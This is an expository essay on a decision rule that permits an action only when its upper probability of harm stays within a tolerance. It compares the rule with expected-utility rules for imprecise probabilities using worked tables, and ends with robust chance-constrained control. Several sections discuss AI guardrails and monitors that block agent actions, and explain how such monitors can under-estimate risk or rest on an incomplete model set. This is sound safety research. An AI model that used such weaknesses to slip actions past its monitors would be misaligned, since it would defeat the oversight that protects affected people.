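# Permitting an action only when its upper probability of harm is below a limit

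## The rule and the ideas it rests on

The threshold rule permits an action if and only if the probability of harm is at or below a fixed limit under every probability distribution that the decision-maker judges plausible. It is designed for choices in which nobody knows the exact probability of harm. Versions of it appear in control engineering, satellite operations and, more recently, AI safety research. The rule belongs to the theory of imprecise probabilities, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than the single distribution used in standard theory.

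Suppose an operator at a chemical plant wants to open a valve, which could cause a toxic leak. The operator has three plausible models of the plant, which give leak probabilities of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and the limit is 0.01. The threshold rule forbids opening the valve because 0.03 is above the limit. It would still forbid this if ten more models gave probabilities near zero.

A more familiar method is to weight each model by its credibility and compare the weighted average probability of harm with the limit. With equal weights the average is about 0.012, which is also too high. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 it falls to about 0.003, and the valve may open. Under this method, the valve may open whenever the most pessimistic model has a weight below about 0.23, however the operator divides the rest.

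The case for opening the valve therefore depends heavily on the weights. If they rest on a long record of leaks, 0.003 is a respectable estimate and refusing looks overcautious. If the operator more or less made them up, there is little basis for permitting the valve to be opened. The threshold rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use weights. Once a model is plausible enough to include, the rule applies the limit to its figure without discounting it.

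### Definitions

A credal set is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker judges plausible. Control theorists call it an ambiguity set. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) both take the set to be closed and convex. Convexity means that if two distributions are in the set, every weighted average of them is too. Convexity makes no difference to the threshold rule, because no average of the operator's three figures, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, can exceed 0.03. Adding all the averages to the three models therefore does not change the highest figure.

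The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the lower probability is the lowest. If an infinite set has no highest figure, the upper probability is the smallest number that none of the figures exceeds. The upper probability of harm equals one minus the lower probability of no harm, so if a leak has an upper probability of 0.03, the lower probability of no leak is 0.97. The operator's limit of 0.01 on the upper probability of harm is therefore equivalent to requiring that the safe outcome have a lower probability of at least 0.99.

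The tolerance, written ε, is the highest upper probability of harm at which an action is still allowed. Write H for harm, 𝒫 for the credal set, and p(H | a) for the probability that a distribution p gives to harm if the decision-maker takes action a. The threshold rule is then:

$$\text{permit } a \iff \overline{P}(H \mid a) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(H \mid a) \le \varepsilon$$

The permitted set contains all the available actions that pass the test. When an action fails, the operator takes a default action instead, such as waiting or handing over to a backup controller.

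### A unanimity test

The upper probability of harm is the highest probability of harm given by any distribution in the credal set. It is at most the tolerance ε exactly when every distribution's probability is at most ε, so the rule refuses an action if even one distribution puts the probability of harm above ε. The distributions don't have to give the same probability. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule permits an action whose probability of harm ranges from 0.0001 to 0.009 across the set.

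The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a credal set as a committee, with each distribution representing one member's opinions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a committee to argue for considering the worst case. Its members are wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the member with the correct theory may be in a minority, and the committee may approve something dangerous. If it instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher than that.

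The argument is short, and it is valid. It also rests entirely on the correct theory having a seat on the committee.

A credal set can be a list of rival models, but it can also come from not knowing how several risks depend on one another. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. In the paper's example, an agent runs a redaction tool on one file, merges the result with a second file, and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if the second file was, or if the first was and the redaction failed.

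If the three events are independent, the first route to a leak has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a leak by either route is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. But the events may be dependent. If the tool fails only on sensitive files, the probability of the first route rises to 0.1, and if the two routes also never coincide, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The credal set here contains every joint distribution that matches the three given probabilities, and the upper probability of a leak is 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.28, the threshold rule blocks the command, while a monitor that assumes independence allows it.

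The gap of 0.028 is small, but it grows as the number of failures required for a leak increases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of failures drives the estimate towards zero. But if the failures share a cause, they may all happen together, and the real risk stays near the probability of the least likely failure.

### Filter and constraint

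One of the two ways people use the rule is as a filter, which determines only which actions are allowed. A person or another program then chooses among them. *Right-to-Act* (2026) describes a protocol of this type for AI systems. It calls the protocol non-compensatory, meaning that an action that fails one required condition stays blocked, however well it does on the others. The protocol computes no overall score in which strengths could offset a failure.

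The rule is a constraint that determines which actions are permitted, and a second criterion then picks the best of them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes policy-enforcement software that removes actions that break a hard requirement or exceed a risk ceiling. The AI agent is then free to pursue its task as well as it can with the actions that remain. In optimisation problems, engineers express the rule as a robust chance constraint, which limits the probability of harm under every distribution in the credal set.

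The objection that the rule ignores benefits applies differently depending on whether the rule is used as a filter or a constraint. It is true of a filter, but perhaps irrelevant if someone else is responsible for weighing benefits. The objection has to be more specific when the rule is a constraint, because benefits do count then, though only in choosing among permitted actions.

Suppose the valve has three settings, with upper probabilities of a leak of 0.0001, 0.009 and 0.011, and the plant earns 10, 11 and 1,000 units from them. The tolerance is still 0.01, so the filter passes the first two settings. If the second criterion is earnings alone, the operator picks the middle setting and accepts an upper probability ninety times higher for one extra unit, because reductions in risk below the tolerance don't count. Including the cost of a leak in the second criterion can soften this oddity.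 The operator also may not accept a further 0.002 of upper probability for another 989 units, because no amount of earnings can justify exceeding the tolerance. Any fixed limit has this effect.

If the second criterion is expected utility, the ranking of the permitted actions may depend on which distribution in the credal set is used, so the decision-maker needs another rule to compare them. Troffaes compares the leading candidates. Gamma-maximin picks the action with the highest lower expected utility, E-admissibility keeps every action that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution, and maximality discards an action only if some single other action has higher expected utility under all of them. These rules compare actions with one another, and with finitely many actions they always leave at least one. When harm is a plain event such as a leak, the threshold rule evaluates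 each action separately and can leave none.

### Why the rule arises in AI safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in dangerous settings should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or bound that outsiders can audit. The world model may return a set of distributions for each action, which is useful because human behaviour is too complicated for a model that is both accurate and readable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a class of possible behaviours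 and requiring the verifier to confirm safety for each one, which is the unanimity test again. Their formal definition requires only that the verifier's result fall in some permissible range. When the result is an upper bound on the probability of harm and the range runs from zero to ε, a guardrail (a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that fail) is applying the threshold rule.

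### Four choices

Anyone applying the rule must first decide what counts as harm, how wide to make the credal set, what tolerance to set, and what the default action is.

The rule treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, so it ignores severity. Slight exposure to a gas and fatal exposure count the same unless the user sets a separate limit for each. The result also depends on what the user counts as a single event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a monitor that must stop an agent from passing on messages about a certain company. A classifier gives one message a probability of 0.45 of being about that company, and another message 0.25. A monitor that tests each message separately against a limit of 0.5 allows both, although the probability that at least one is about the company could be as high as 0.7. The user must also decide whether to count all harm or only harm beyond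 what would have happened anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann gives an example of a specification that counts only the additional harm. It sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

Adding a distribution to the credal set can raise the upper probability of harm but never lower it, so a larger set permits the same actions or fewer. If the set holds a single distribution, the rule reduces to an ordinary chance constraint. If it holds every distribution, any action that could conceivably do harm has an upper probability of harm of one. Whoever chooses the set has to leave some distributions out at the start, because ordinary evidence will not narrow a set that holds them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty belief inertia. If the initial probabilities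 of a hypothesis fill the whole range from zero to one, they still fill it after such evidence comes in.

Leaving the correct model out of the credal set is also dangerous. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues, against the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues, that if the whole class of world models is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality. In reply to a similar worry, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the credal set is wide enough.

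The tolerance means little until the user says what it covers. If a hundred independent actions each have a 0.01 probability of causing harm, the probability that at least one does is about 0.63. The tolerance's effect also depends on the credal set. An operator who dislikes the refusal at the chemical plant can get the valve opened either by raising ε to 0.03 or by removing the third model. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have collective deliberation set the acceptable level of risk. Ammann treats how affected people could legitimately settle such levels as an open research problem.

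The risk of the default action is easy to overlook because the action sounds like doing nothing. Sometimes that is close to the truth. In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' design, the monitor blocks the command, discards the projected result and sends the agent feedback so that it can try something else. But doing nothing can be dangerous, as when pressure builds behind a closed valve. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off while the car is moving. They conclude that such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. If the default action would itself fail the test, refusing the proposed action still leaves an unacceptable risk.

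### Two charges

One objection to the rule is that it is too conservative. A single pessimistic model can block an action that all the others would allow, and more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues, who favour guardrails of this general type, concede that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large body of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as an open question whether one can avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it. Approximation can make the rule more conservative still. The exact upper probability is often too slow to calculate while an agent waits, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute a figure that is never below it but may be above it. Their method never permits an action that the exact calculation would block, but it blocks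 some that the exact calculation would permit. A refusal can still be correct when most models put the probability of harm below the limit, as the operator's was if the true probability of a leak was 0.03.

The other objection is that the rule ignores benefits. It forbids an action with an upper probability of harm of 0.011 whether the action would save a thousand lives or a minute of time, and it permits a pointless action at 0.009. People often confuse the two objections because both are complaints that the rule forbids too much. But the objection about benefits applies even if the operator learns the true probability distribution, so that the credal set shrinks to that one member and no pessimistic model affects the decision. If the true probability of a leak is 0.011, the valve stays shut regardless of what the plant or anyone else would have gained from opening it.

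## One decision table under five rules

Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all use expected utility, which counts both gains and losses. The threshold rule depends only on the probability of harm, so it can forbid an action that the other four all recommend and permit one that they all reject. Two small tables are enough to show both results.

The first example comes from Troffaes. The decision-maker knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. They can choose one of six gambles, and the choice doesn't affect the coin. Payoffs are in units of utility.

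| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility | Upper probability of a gain below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.88 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 | 0.72 |

If p is the chance of heads, gamble 1 has an expected utility of 4p. Its lower expected utility is 1.12, at p = 0.28, and its upper expected utility is 2.8, at p = 0.7. Someone who used a single value of p would take gamble 2 if p were below 0.4, gamble 3 if it were between 0.4 and two thirds, and gamble 1 if it were higher. Nothing in the evidence favours one value over another, so Troffaes regards any such choice as arbitrary.

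### Four rules based on expected utility

Write E_p[u(a)] for the expected utility of action a under the distribution p. Its smallest value over the credal set 𝒫 is $\underline{E}(a)$ and its largest is $\overline{E}(a)$. Gamma-maximin picks the action with the highest lower expected utility:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \underline{E}(a) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p[u(a)]$$

Gamble 5 wins with 2.35, just ahead of gamble 3 with 2.28.

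*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) derives this rule from axioms about preference. It starts with Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment about two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while the numbers of black and red balls in urn B are unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between black and red within an urn, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because it would have to give both black and red in urn B a probability below a half.

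Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people who know too little about urn B consider a set of distributions and value each bet at its lowest expected utility. If the set covers every possible mix of balls, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour is $0 for urn B and $50 for urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms weaken one requirement of standard expected utility theory. Under the standard theory, someone who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble, where mixing means letting a chance device decide which gamble to play. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third gamble is a sure payoff. The coin example shows why. Gamma-maximin ranks gamble 5 above gamble 3. Suppose each is replaced with a lottery that plays gamble 2 one time in five and the original gamble otherwise. The lottery with gamble 3 has an expected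 utility of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, because gamble 2 pays well exactly when gamble 3 pays less. The lottery with gamble 5 has a lower expected utility of 2.12, so the ranking reverses. The reversal is reasonable because gambles 2 and 3 hedge each other, and combining them protects the decision-maker against not knowing p.

The theorem also assumes that a mixture of two equally good gambles is never worse than either one, along with a few standard conditions such as transitivity. A person's preferences satisfy all these assumptions if and only if the person ranks gambles by lower expected utility over some closed, convex credal set. This is a strong defence of Gamma-maximin for a single choice, though Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against the rule for sequential decisions.

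Interval dominance is much more permissive. It discards an action only if the action's best expected utility is below some other action's worst. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, point out that this amounts to comparing every action with the Gamma-maximin choice:

$$\text{keep } a \iff \overline{E}(a) \ge \max_b \underline{E}(b)$$

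The figure to reach is 2.35. Gamble 4 can manage at most 2.3, so it goes, and the other five gambles stay.

Gamble 6 is lucky to survive. Its expected utility is below gamble 1's at every permitted value of p, by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is still 0.02 when p = 0.7. Interval dominance misses this because it compares one gamble at its best value of p with another at its worst. Maximality compares the two at the same p:

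$$\text{keep } a \iff \text{there is no } b \text{ with } \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p[u(b) - u(a)] > 0$$

The statistician Peter Walley advocated this rule. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) traces the term "maximal" to Amartya Sen's work on social choice. In the coin example, maximality removes gambles 4 and 6 and leaves 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, keeps an action only if it is the best of all the available actions under at least one distribution in the set:

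$$\text{keep } a \iff \text{some } p \in \mathcal{P} \text{ has } E_p[u(a)] \ge E_p[u(b)] \text{ for every } b$$

E-admissibility removes gamble 5. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that maximality lets an action rely on a different distribution against each rival, while E-admissibility requires one distribution that works against all of them. Gamble 5 beats gamble 2 only if p is above 0.4125 and beats gamble 3 only if p is below 0.35, so it can survive each comparison separately, but no value of p makes it the best gamble. Troffaes adds that the lottery over gambles 2 and 3 beats it outright, 2.4 to 2.35, and suggests that perhaps nobody should regard gamble 5 as optimal. No such lottery can beat an E-admissible gamble under every distribution.

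So Gamma-maximin picks a gamble that isn't best under any distribution, even though the rule looks cautious. Levi objects to this. He first restricts the choice to the E-admissible options, but then allows a decision-maker to choose among them by lower expected utility, which here would select gamble 3. Anyone who needs a single answer needs some further step like this. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes the same point about maximality, interval dominance and E-admissibility, which return sets of actions and so need an extra convention to select one.

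### The threshold rule on the same coin

The threshold rule needs a definition of harm, which the table doesn't give. Suppose harm means a gain below 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.1. Gambles 3 and 5 pass because they never yield less than 1. The others fail because each yields less than 1 on one side of the coin, and that side has an upper probability of at least 0.7.

If harm means a gain below 0, only gamble 6 can cause it. The permitted set is now gambles 1 to 5, including gamble 4, which all the other rules reject. Gamble 4 has a lower expected utility than gamble 5 at every permitted value of p, but the threshold rule still permits gamble 4 because lower expected utility does not count as harm. If the threshold rule serves as a constraint, the second criterion should eliminate gamble 4, and any of the four rules above would do so.

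The tolerance hardly matters in this example, because any ε below 0.7 gives the same two answers. The answers depend more on where the line is drawn between harm and a merely poor result. The rule permits five gambles with the line at 0, two with the line at 1, and only gamble 5 with the line at 2.1. With the line at 2.5, every gamble has a side that counts as harm, so the rule permits none.

The other rules have no such line. They count a gain of 0.9 as slightly worse than a gain of 1.1. This is an advantage when utilities are easy to measure, but less of one when the two outcomes differ in whether somebody gets hurt.

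### Two faults

In the coin example the threshold rule can be more permissive than its rivals, but in a second table it is much stricter. Suppose an operator has a machine that may have one of two hidden faults, but not both. The probability of fault 1 is between 0.001 and 0.005, and the probability of fault 2 is between 0.005 and 0.03. Any combination of values in these ranges is possible. The operator can wait, run the machine carefully, or run it at full power. Running it carefully fails under fault 1, and running it at full power fails under fault 2. Either failure causes harm, with a utility of −100.

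| Action | No fault | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Lower expected utility | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful operation | 5 | −100 | 5 | 4.475 | 0.005 |
| Full operation | 10 | 10 | −100 | 6.7 | 0.03 |

The lower expected utility of careful operation is 0.995 × 5 − 0.005 × 100 = 4.475, and that of full operation is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. Gamma-maximin therefore picks full operation, as do all the other rules. Even interval dominance discards both careful operation and waiting, because the expected utility of careful operation is at most 4.895, which is below full operation's minimum of 6.7.

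With ε = 0.01, the threshold rule permits waiting and careful operation but forbids full operation, the one action that the other four rules keep.

Full operation has the highest expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational when its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational when its lower expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. Full operation passes both tests against either alternative. The objective test and the threshold rule each set a condition that must hold under every distribution, but the objective test compares the expected utilities of two actions, while the threshold rule compares one action's probability of harm with a limit.

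The true probability of fault 2 determines which of the two criticisms applies to this refusal. If it is 0.005, the rule forbids full operation only because the credal set is wide, so the rule is too cautious. If it is 0.03, an ordinary chance constraint using the true distribution would also forbid full operation, so the only criticism left is that the rule ignores benefits.

The rules that recommend full operation are also open to an objection. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) argue that Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility protect against not knowing the distribution but still average over outcomes, so they may accept a known, severe risk. In one of their experiments, a simulated drive to a target, a short route crosses three hazardous squares. It has a better average result than a safe detour but ends in a crash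 on about 27% of drives. A planner that maximised expected reward took the short route every time. A second planner gave extra weight to bad outcomes but relied on a single estimate of the crash probability. It also took the short route while it had little data, because with no crash on record its estimate was zero. Only a planner that combined a credal set with extra weight on bad outcomes avoided crashing throughout.

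A threshold rule with a tolerance of 0.01 would also forbid the short route, both before and after the data came in, provided the credal set included the true crash rate. It would do so without weighing crashes against time saved.

### The implied price of harm

Gamma-maximin can be made to agree with the threshold rule about the machine by raising the cost of harm. Let harm have a utility of −C instead of −100. The lower expected utilities become:

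$$\underline{E}(\text{careful}) = 4.975 - 0.005C, \qquad \underline{E}(\text{full}) = 9.7 - 0.03C$$

They are equal when 0.025C = 4.725, which gives C = 189. Gamma-maximin picks full operation when C is below 189, careful operation when C is between 189 and 995, and waiting when C is above 995.

Under E-admissibility, the set of permitted actions changes more slowly as the cost of harm rises. Careful operation becomes admissible at a cost of about 162, but full operation also remains admissible until the cost reaches 1,990, because until then it is the best choice under the most optimistic distribution. E-admissibility therefore does little to help an operator rule out dangerous actions unless the cost of harm is very high.

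An operator who follows the threshold rule and chooses careful operation over full operation is acting as though harm were a loss of at least 189. This figure, the implied price of harm, can be useful because it shows how much the operator gives up to meet the limit. The tolerance of 0.01 looks too strict for this decision if the operator is confident that the loss from harm is 100, but reasonable if a figure of 300 would not have surprised them.

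The loss from harm that the tolerance implies also depends on how much full operation earns. If full operation earned 100 instead of 10 and nothing else changed, gamma-maximin would prefer careful operation to full operation only if the loss from harm exceeded 3,681. But a loss that large would make careful operation worse than waiting, so no single loss can justify both refusing full operation and accepting careful operation. The threshold rule, with lower expected utility as the second criterion, still recommends that combination when the loss from harm is 100. When full operation earns less than about 31, the limit could be described as a larger loss assigned to harm, but above that figure it is a different kind of rule, because no loss would make gamma-maximin choose careful operation.

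### Widening the credal set

The rules also respond in opposite ways when the decision-maker knows less. The table below uses the original payoffs, with harm at −100 and ε = 0.01, and each row has a wider credal set than the one before. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance happen to agree in every row, so they share a column.

| Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Threshold rule permits | Gamma-maximin picks | The other three rules keep |
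|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.01 | all three actions | full operation | full operation |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.03 | waiting, careful operation | full operation | full operation |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.06 | waiting, careful operation | careful operation | careful operation, full operation |
| any probability | any probability | waiting | waiting | all three actions |

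As the credal set grows, the permitted set shrinks from three actions to one, while the list in the last column grows from one to three. Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, sharper beliefs leave fewer optimal decisions, which Troffaes counts as an advantage. Under the threshold rule, sharper beliefs can only add to the permitted set.

The bottom row represents complete ignorance. Full operation is best if there is certainly no fault, and careful operation is best if fault 2 is certain. If exactly one fault is certain to be present and each is equally likely, the expected utility is −47.5 for careful operation and −45 for full operation, so waiting is best. All three actions are therefore E-admissible. The threshold rule forbids both full and careful operation, because each has an upper probability of harm of one.

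Gamma-maximin also leaves waiting as the only choice. Löhr and colleagues note that when every distribution is allowed, it becomes the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which compares actions by their worst possible outcomes. Here the worst outcome is 0 for waiting and −100 for each of the other two actions.

An operator who knows nothing about the machine may run it at full power under E-admissibility, but may not switch it on under the threshold rule. Levi would say that E-admissibility only shows that expected utility can't settle the matter, and that the operator may then turn to a second criterion such as security. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes safety depend entirely on the second criterion.

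The threshold rule permits an action that cannot cause harm, even when the decision-maker knows nothing about the probabilities. With the harm line at 1, for example, gambles 3 and 5 pass whatever the coin's distribution, because neither can pay less than 1.

### Judging each action alone

Because the four rules based on expected utility compare actions with one another, whether they permit an action can depend on what else is available. In an example from Levi, the decision-maker knows nothing about which of two hypotheses is true. One gamble gains 55 under the first hypothesis and loses 45 under the second. Another gamble swaps these payoffs. The decision-maker can also refuse both and get 0.

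If only one of the gambles is on offer, refusing is E-admissible, because the gamble is worse than refusing under some distributions. Adding the second gamble makes refusing no longer E-admissible, because under every distribution at least one of the gambles has an expected utility of 5 or more. Levi accepts this as a consequence of having indeterminate probabilities, and denies that it is irrational. He then lowers every payoff of the two gambles by 10. Both now have an expected utility of −5 when the hypotheses are equally likely, so refusing becomes E-admissible again. Maximality keeps all three options in both versions, and Levi criticises it for treating the two versions alike.

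Under the threshold rule, whether an action is permitted does not depend on which other options are available. If harm means losing 40 or more, both gambles have an upper probability of harm of one in either version, and refusing has an upper probability of zero. This makes the rule convenient for a guardrail, which may receive one proposed action at a time with no list of alternatives, and which needs to calculate only one upper probability for that action. Nakharutai and colleagues count 2k − 1 optimisation problems to apply interval dominance to k options, or 11 for six gambles. Troffaes counts k² − k for maximality, or 30 for six gambles.

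A drawback of this rule is that it can forbid every action. If waiting had an upper probability of harm of 0.02 because the machine deteriorated, and careful operation had one of 0.015, the rule would forbid all three actions, while Gamma-maximin would still select one.

Judging actions one at a time also gives the operator a reason to choose at random. Full operation fails on its own because its upper probability of harm, 0.03, is too high. But the operator could let a random draw select full operation with probability 0.2 and careful operation with probability 0.8. This plan passes, because its upper probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.01. Its lower expected utility is 4.92, better than the 4.475 from careful operation alone. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, observes that maximising the worst-case expected utility can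 also favour random choices, though this makes behaviour less consistent. Applying the harm limit after the draw solves the problem, because full operation then fails whenever the draw selects it.

### Severity

If careful operation had a utility of −10,000 under fault 1 instead of −100, its lower expected utility would fall from 4.475 to about −45, and Gamma-maximin would rank it far below waiting. The threshold rule would still permit it, because its upper probability of harm would still be 0.005 and the rule does not depend on severity.

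Simeone describes the same limitation in value-at-risk, a measure used in engineering and finance. An action's value-at-risk at the 1% level is the highest utility that the action has at least a 99% probability of reaching. Requiring this figure to stay above the harm line under every distribution is the same as applying the threshold rule with ε = 0.01. Simeone points out that such a guarantee controls how often failures happen but gives no information about how bad they are.

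The usual remedy is conditional value-at-risk, which averages the worst 1% of outcomes. When fault 1 has a probability of 0.005, the worst 1% for careful operation is half failures and half ordinary gains of 5. The average is −47.5 if a failure loses 100, and −4,997.5 if it loses 10,000. The value-at-risk is 5 in both cases.

Löhr and colleagues build on this measure. Their rule ignores losses below a chosen cutoff and applies Gamma-maximin to the amounts by which other losses exceed it. It treats all tolerable outcomes alike, as the threshold rule does, but it also distinguishes a bad failure from a catastrophic one, which the threshold rule does not.

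### When the two rules nearly coincide

Gamma-maximin and the threshold rule are closer than these examples suggest. Suppose that the decision-maker cares about nothing except avoiding harm, so that utility is −1 if harm happens and 0 otherwise. An action's expected utility is then minus its probability of harm, and its lower expected utility is minus its upper probability of harm:

$$\underline{E}(a) = -\overline{P}(H \mid a)$$

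With this utility function, Gamma-maximin picks the action with the smallest upper probability of harm, and the threshold rule accepts every action whose lower expected utility is at least −ε. The threshold rule is therefore the satisficing form of Gamma-maximin. Satisficing is economists' term for accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

In the machine example, the lower expected utilities become 0, −0.005 and −0.03. Gamma-maximin picks waiting, and would do so even if careful operation cured a disease, because this utility function counts only harm. The threshold rule is more permissive, accepting both waiting and careful operation and leaving a second criterion to choose between them. The equivalence also suggests that when no action passes, an operator can fall back on the one with the smallest upper probability of harm, which is the action Gamma-maximin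 picks with this same utility function.

The equivalence fails when utility includes anything besides harm. The benefit of full operation then counts toward the lower expected utility and can offset the risk, as it did in the original table.

### Why set a limit if harm already has a cost?

The figure of −100 is supposed to include everything bad about harm. If it does, forbidding full operation seems to count the harm twice, because the calculation already subtracted it under the worst distribution in the set, and full operation still ranked first.

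Doubt about the cost of harm is not enough to justify a limit on its probability. The doubt does matter to Gamma-maximin, which changes its recommendation if harm costs more than 189 instead of 100, and estimates of the cost of a death or a large chemical leak can easily be out by a factor of two. The threshold rule avoids this problem because it forbids full operation whatever harm costs. But Levi's theory can also handle the doubt, since it allows a set of utility functions alongside the set of distributions. If the operator thinks that harm costs between 50 and 250, and takes the worst case over both sets, the lower expected utility is 3.725 for careful operation and 2.2 for full operation. Gamma-maximin then picks careful operation without any limit. The threshold rule also requires somebody to choose the tolerance ε, and a person who can't say whether harm costs 100 or 250 may find it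 no easier to say whether ε should be 0.01 or 0.03.

An argument from rights supports a limit even if the price put on harm is right. Suppose the people at risk live next to the machine and receive none of its earnings. Adding their losses to the operator's gains implies that a large enough profit can justify injuring them. Many views about rights reject this, at least when those people haven't consented. A limit is consistent with these views because no gain to the operator can override it.

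*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) works out the strict version of this idea for a single known distribution. Its "Safety First" axiom ranks options by their probability of safety and considers utility only to break ties, so no gain in utility can make up for any increase in the probability of harm. Taken literally, this would forbid nearly everything useful. Careful operation has a probability of harm of at least 0.001 and waiting has none, so waiting ranks higher however much careful operation earns. The threshold rule avoids this problem by treating all upper probabilities up to ε as equally acceptable, but its defenders have to explain why the neighbours have a right against a risk of 0.011 but not one of 0.009. They can reply that people constantly impose small risks on one another, for example by driving, and that a workable right against risk has to start somewhere. This is true, but it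 doesn't determine what ε should be.

The most practical argument for the threshold rule is that a regulator can enforce it without knowing what the machine earns. Under Gamma-maximin, the regulator has to rely on the operator's account of the benefits, which the operator has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the regulator sets the loss from harm at 250. Gamma-maximin then chooses careful operation, with a lower expected utility of 3.725, over full operation, with 2.2. If the operator claims that full operation earns 12 instead of 10, its lower expected utility rises to 4.14 and the rule chooses it instead. Under the threshold rule, this exaggeration has no effect on whether full operation is permitted. After an accident, an investigator can also check whether the upper probability of harm was above the limit.

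The operator can still understate the risk. Lowering the top of the range for fault 2 from 0.03 to 0.01 is enough to get full operation permitted. The limit leaves an incentive to mislead, but it reduces what the regulator has to audit. Tests of the machine can also provide evidence about faults, but not about the value of an injury.

These arguments are strongest when one party collects the gains, another bears the harm, and the first party reports the figures. They are much weaker when the same person receives the gains and bears the harm, and the utilities honestly reflect that person's own preferences. A patient may accept a 3% risk of serious harm from an operation because it is the best option under every plausible model. If the patient understands the risk, a 1% limit would seem to override their considered choice without protecting them from anything else.

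## Steering a vehicle past an obstacle: robust chance-constrained control

Engineers who design controllers for vehicles, power grids and chemical plants have long used a rule similar to the threshold rule, called a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a bad event to be at or below a limit. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced it in a 1959 paper, *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Their method is to search for the best plan that meets the constraint, using one known distribution to calculate the probability.

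Let x be the plan and ξ everything the planner is uncertain about, and let F(x, ξ) be positive when the bad event happens. For a vehicle that has to pass a parked van, x is the path, ξ is the error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and F is positive if the two touch. The chance constraint is then:

$$P\big(F(x,\xi) > 0\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The weak point is P. As Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, point out, the planner often has only a limited number of samples, and these may not even come from the true distribution. A robust chance constraint therefore applies the limit to every distribution in a credal set 𝒫:

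$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P\big(F(x,\xi) > 0\big) \le \varepsilon \iff \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P\big(F(x,\xi) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The left side limits the upper probability of harm, so this is the threshold rule. Control engineers usually write the version on the right, which requires the lower probability of safety to be high enough.

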